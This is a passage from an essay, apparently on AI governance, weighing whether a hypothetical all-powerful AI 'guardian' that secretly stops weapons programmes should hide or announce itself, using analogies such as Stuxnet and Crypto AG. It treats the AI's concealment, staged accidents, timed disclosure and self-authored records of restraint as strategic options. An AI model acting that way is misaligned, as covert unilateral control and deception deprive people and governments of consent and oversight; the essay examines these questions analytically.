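A publicly known rule also helps when the guardian makes mistakes. If it watches 1,000 laboratories, 10 of which are making weapons, and it stops all 10 but mistakes 1% of the others for weapons laboratories, it will also wreck about 10 innocent ones. Some of these may be developing vaccines, since that work can look much like weapons research. Their directors could protest to a declared guardian, show their records and ask for a clearer rule. If the guardian were hidden, they would conclude that they had been unlucky, and it would probably repeat the mistake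 because it would never hear from them.

Announcing a ban does not amount to getting people's consent, since a guardian that nobody can resist might publish its rules and ignore every complaint. Still, people can at least argue about a rule they have heard of, whereas they cannot accept or refuse a hidden guardian, or vote to change what it does, however good its intentions.

### Exposure after decades

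A guardian that has hidden for thirty years may still be found out, because physical traces are hard to control. After Israel's 2007 raid, as Even recalls, fuel tanks with Hebrew writing turned up in Turkey, and Israel had to apologise to the Turks.

Revealing an old secret often causes little trouble. Israel admitted in March 2018 that it had destroyed the reactor more than ten years earlier. *Bashar Assad's Deafening Silence*, from the Jerusalem Center for Security and Foreign Affairs, describes Arab commentators calling the admission a finger in Assad's eye, but Assad said nothing. Soviet veterans began to talk about Korea in 1989, and no American leader called for retaliation. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments. The company rigged many of the machines so that its owners could read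 the messages. Journalists revealed this in 2020. Switzerland held an inquiry, but the governments that had bought the machines mostly let the matter drop.

These operations were over, or nearly over, when the public learned of them. Stuxnet, however, accidentally became public in 2010, while the attacks were still going on. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012) reports that Barack Obama responded by speeding them up. Iran did not start a war, but American prosecutors later charged Iranian hackers with attacking dozens of American banks from late 2011 to 2013. Obama never acknowledged Stuxnet. According to ProPublica, he worried that doing so would give terrorists and enemy states a justification for their own attacks.

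Discovering a guardian would be a larger shock than any of these, because the guardian would still exist and would have acted on every country at once. Governments also expect other governments to spy on them and sometimes sabotage them, but few expect to learn that they were never free to build certain weapons.

People would then reinterpret the past. Once they knew that a guardian could cause a fatal stroke, as Tegmark's protector god could, every sudden death of a politician would look suspicious. Suppose the guardian had arranged 100 of 10,000 equally puzzling accidents over thirty years. Each accident would have only a 1% chance of being its work, but the victims' relatives and colleagues would have grounds to wonder in all 10,000 cases.

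This kind of distrust can spread, as it did in Pakistan. In 2011 the CIA used a fake vaccination campaign in its search for Osama bin Laden. After newspapers exposed it, the Taliban used the story to attack vaccination in general. The economists Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann later found that vaccination rates fell more in districts where Islamist parties had more support. Parents there had learned that a vaccinator might be a spy, and they couldn't tell which ones were. A guardian that works through apparent accidents and equipment failures would similarly use ordinary life as cover.

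Whether hiding is worth this risk depends on how likely exposure is and how much worse it would be than an announcement. If announcing the guardian today had a 5% chance of causing a disastrous war of resistance, and exposure after long deception had a 10% chance, hiding would be better only if the chance of exposure were below 50%. Over fifty years, that means less than about 1.4% a year. Governments have kept some secrets that well, but rarely ones that required repeated action all over the world.

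A guardian could improve these odds by choosing when to reveal itself. Israel admitted the 2007 attack when Syria was too weak to respond, and Russia acknowledged the North Korean soldiers when it was claiming victory in Kursk. The manner also matters, and Even distinguishes between letting journalists publish what anonymous officials tell them and making a loud official announcement that includes threats, which an enemy may take as a challenge. A guardian could let rumours grow for years, gradually becoming an open secret before it confirmed anything.

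The guardian could also offer evidence that it had stopped only a few kinds of weapon during decades when it could have taken over. This is the signal of restraint that Carson describes, but it would arrive long after the event. The guardian would probably have written the records that prove its restraint, and it would be showing them to people who had just found out how well it could deceive them.
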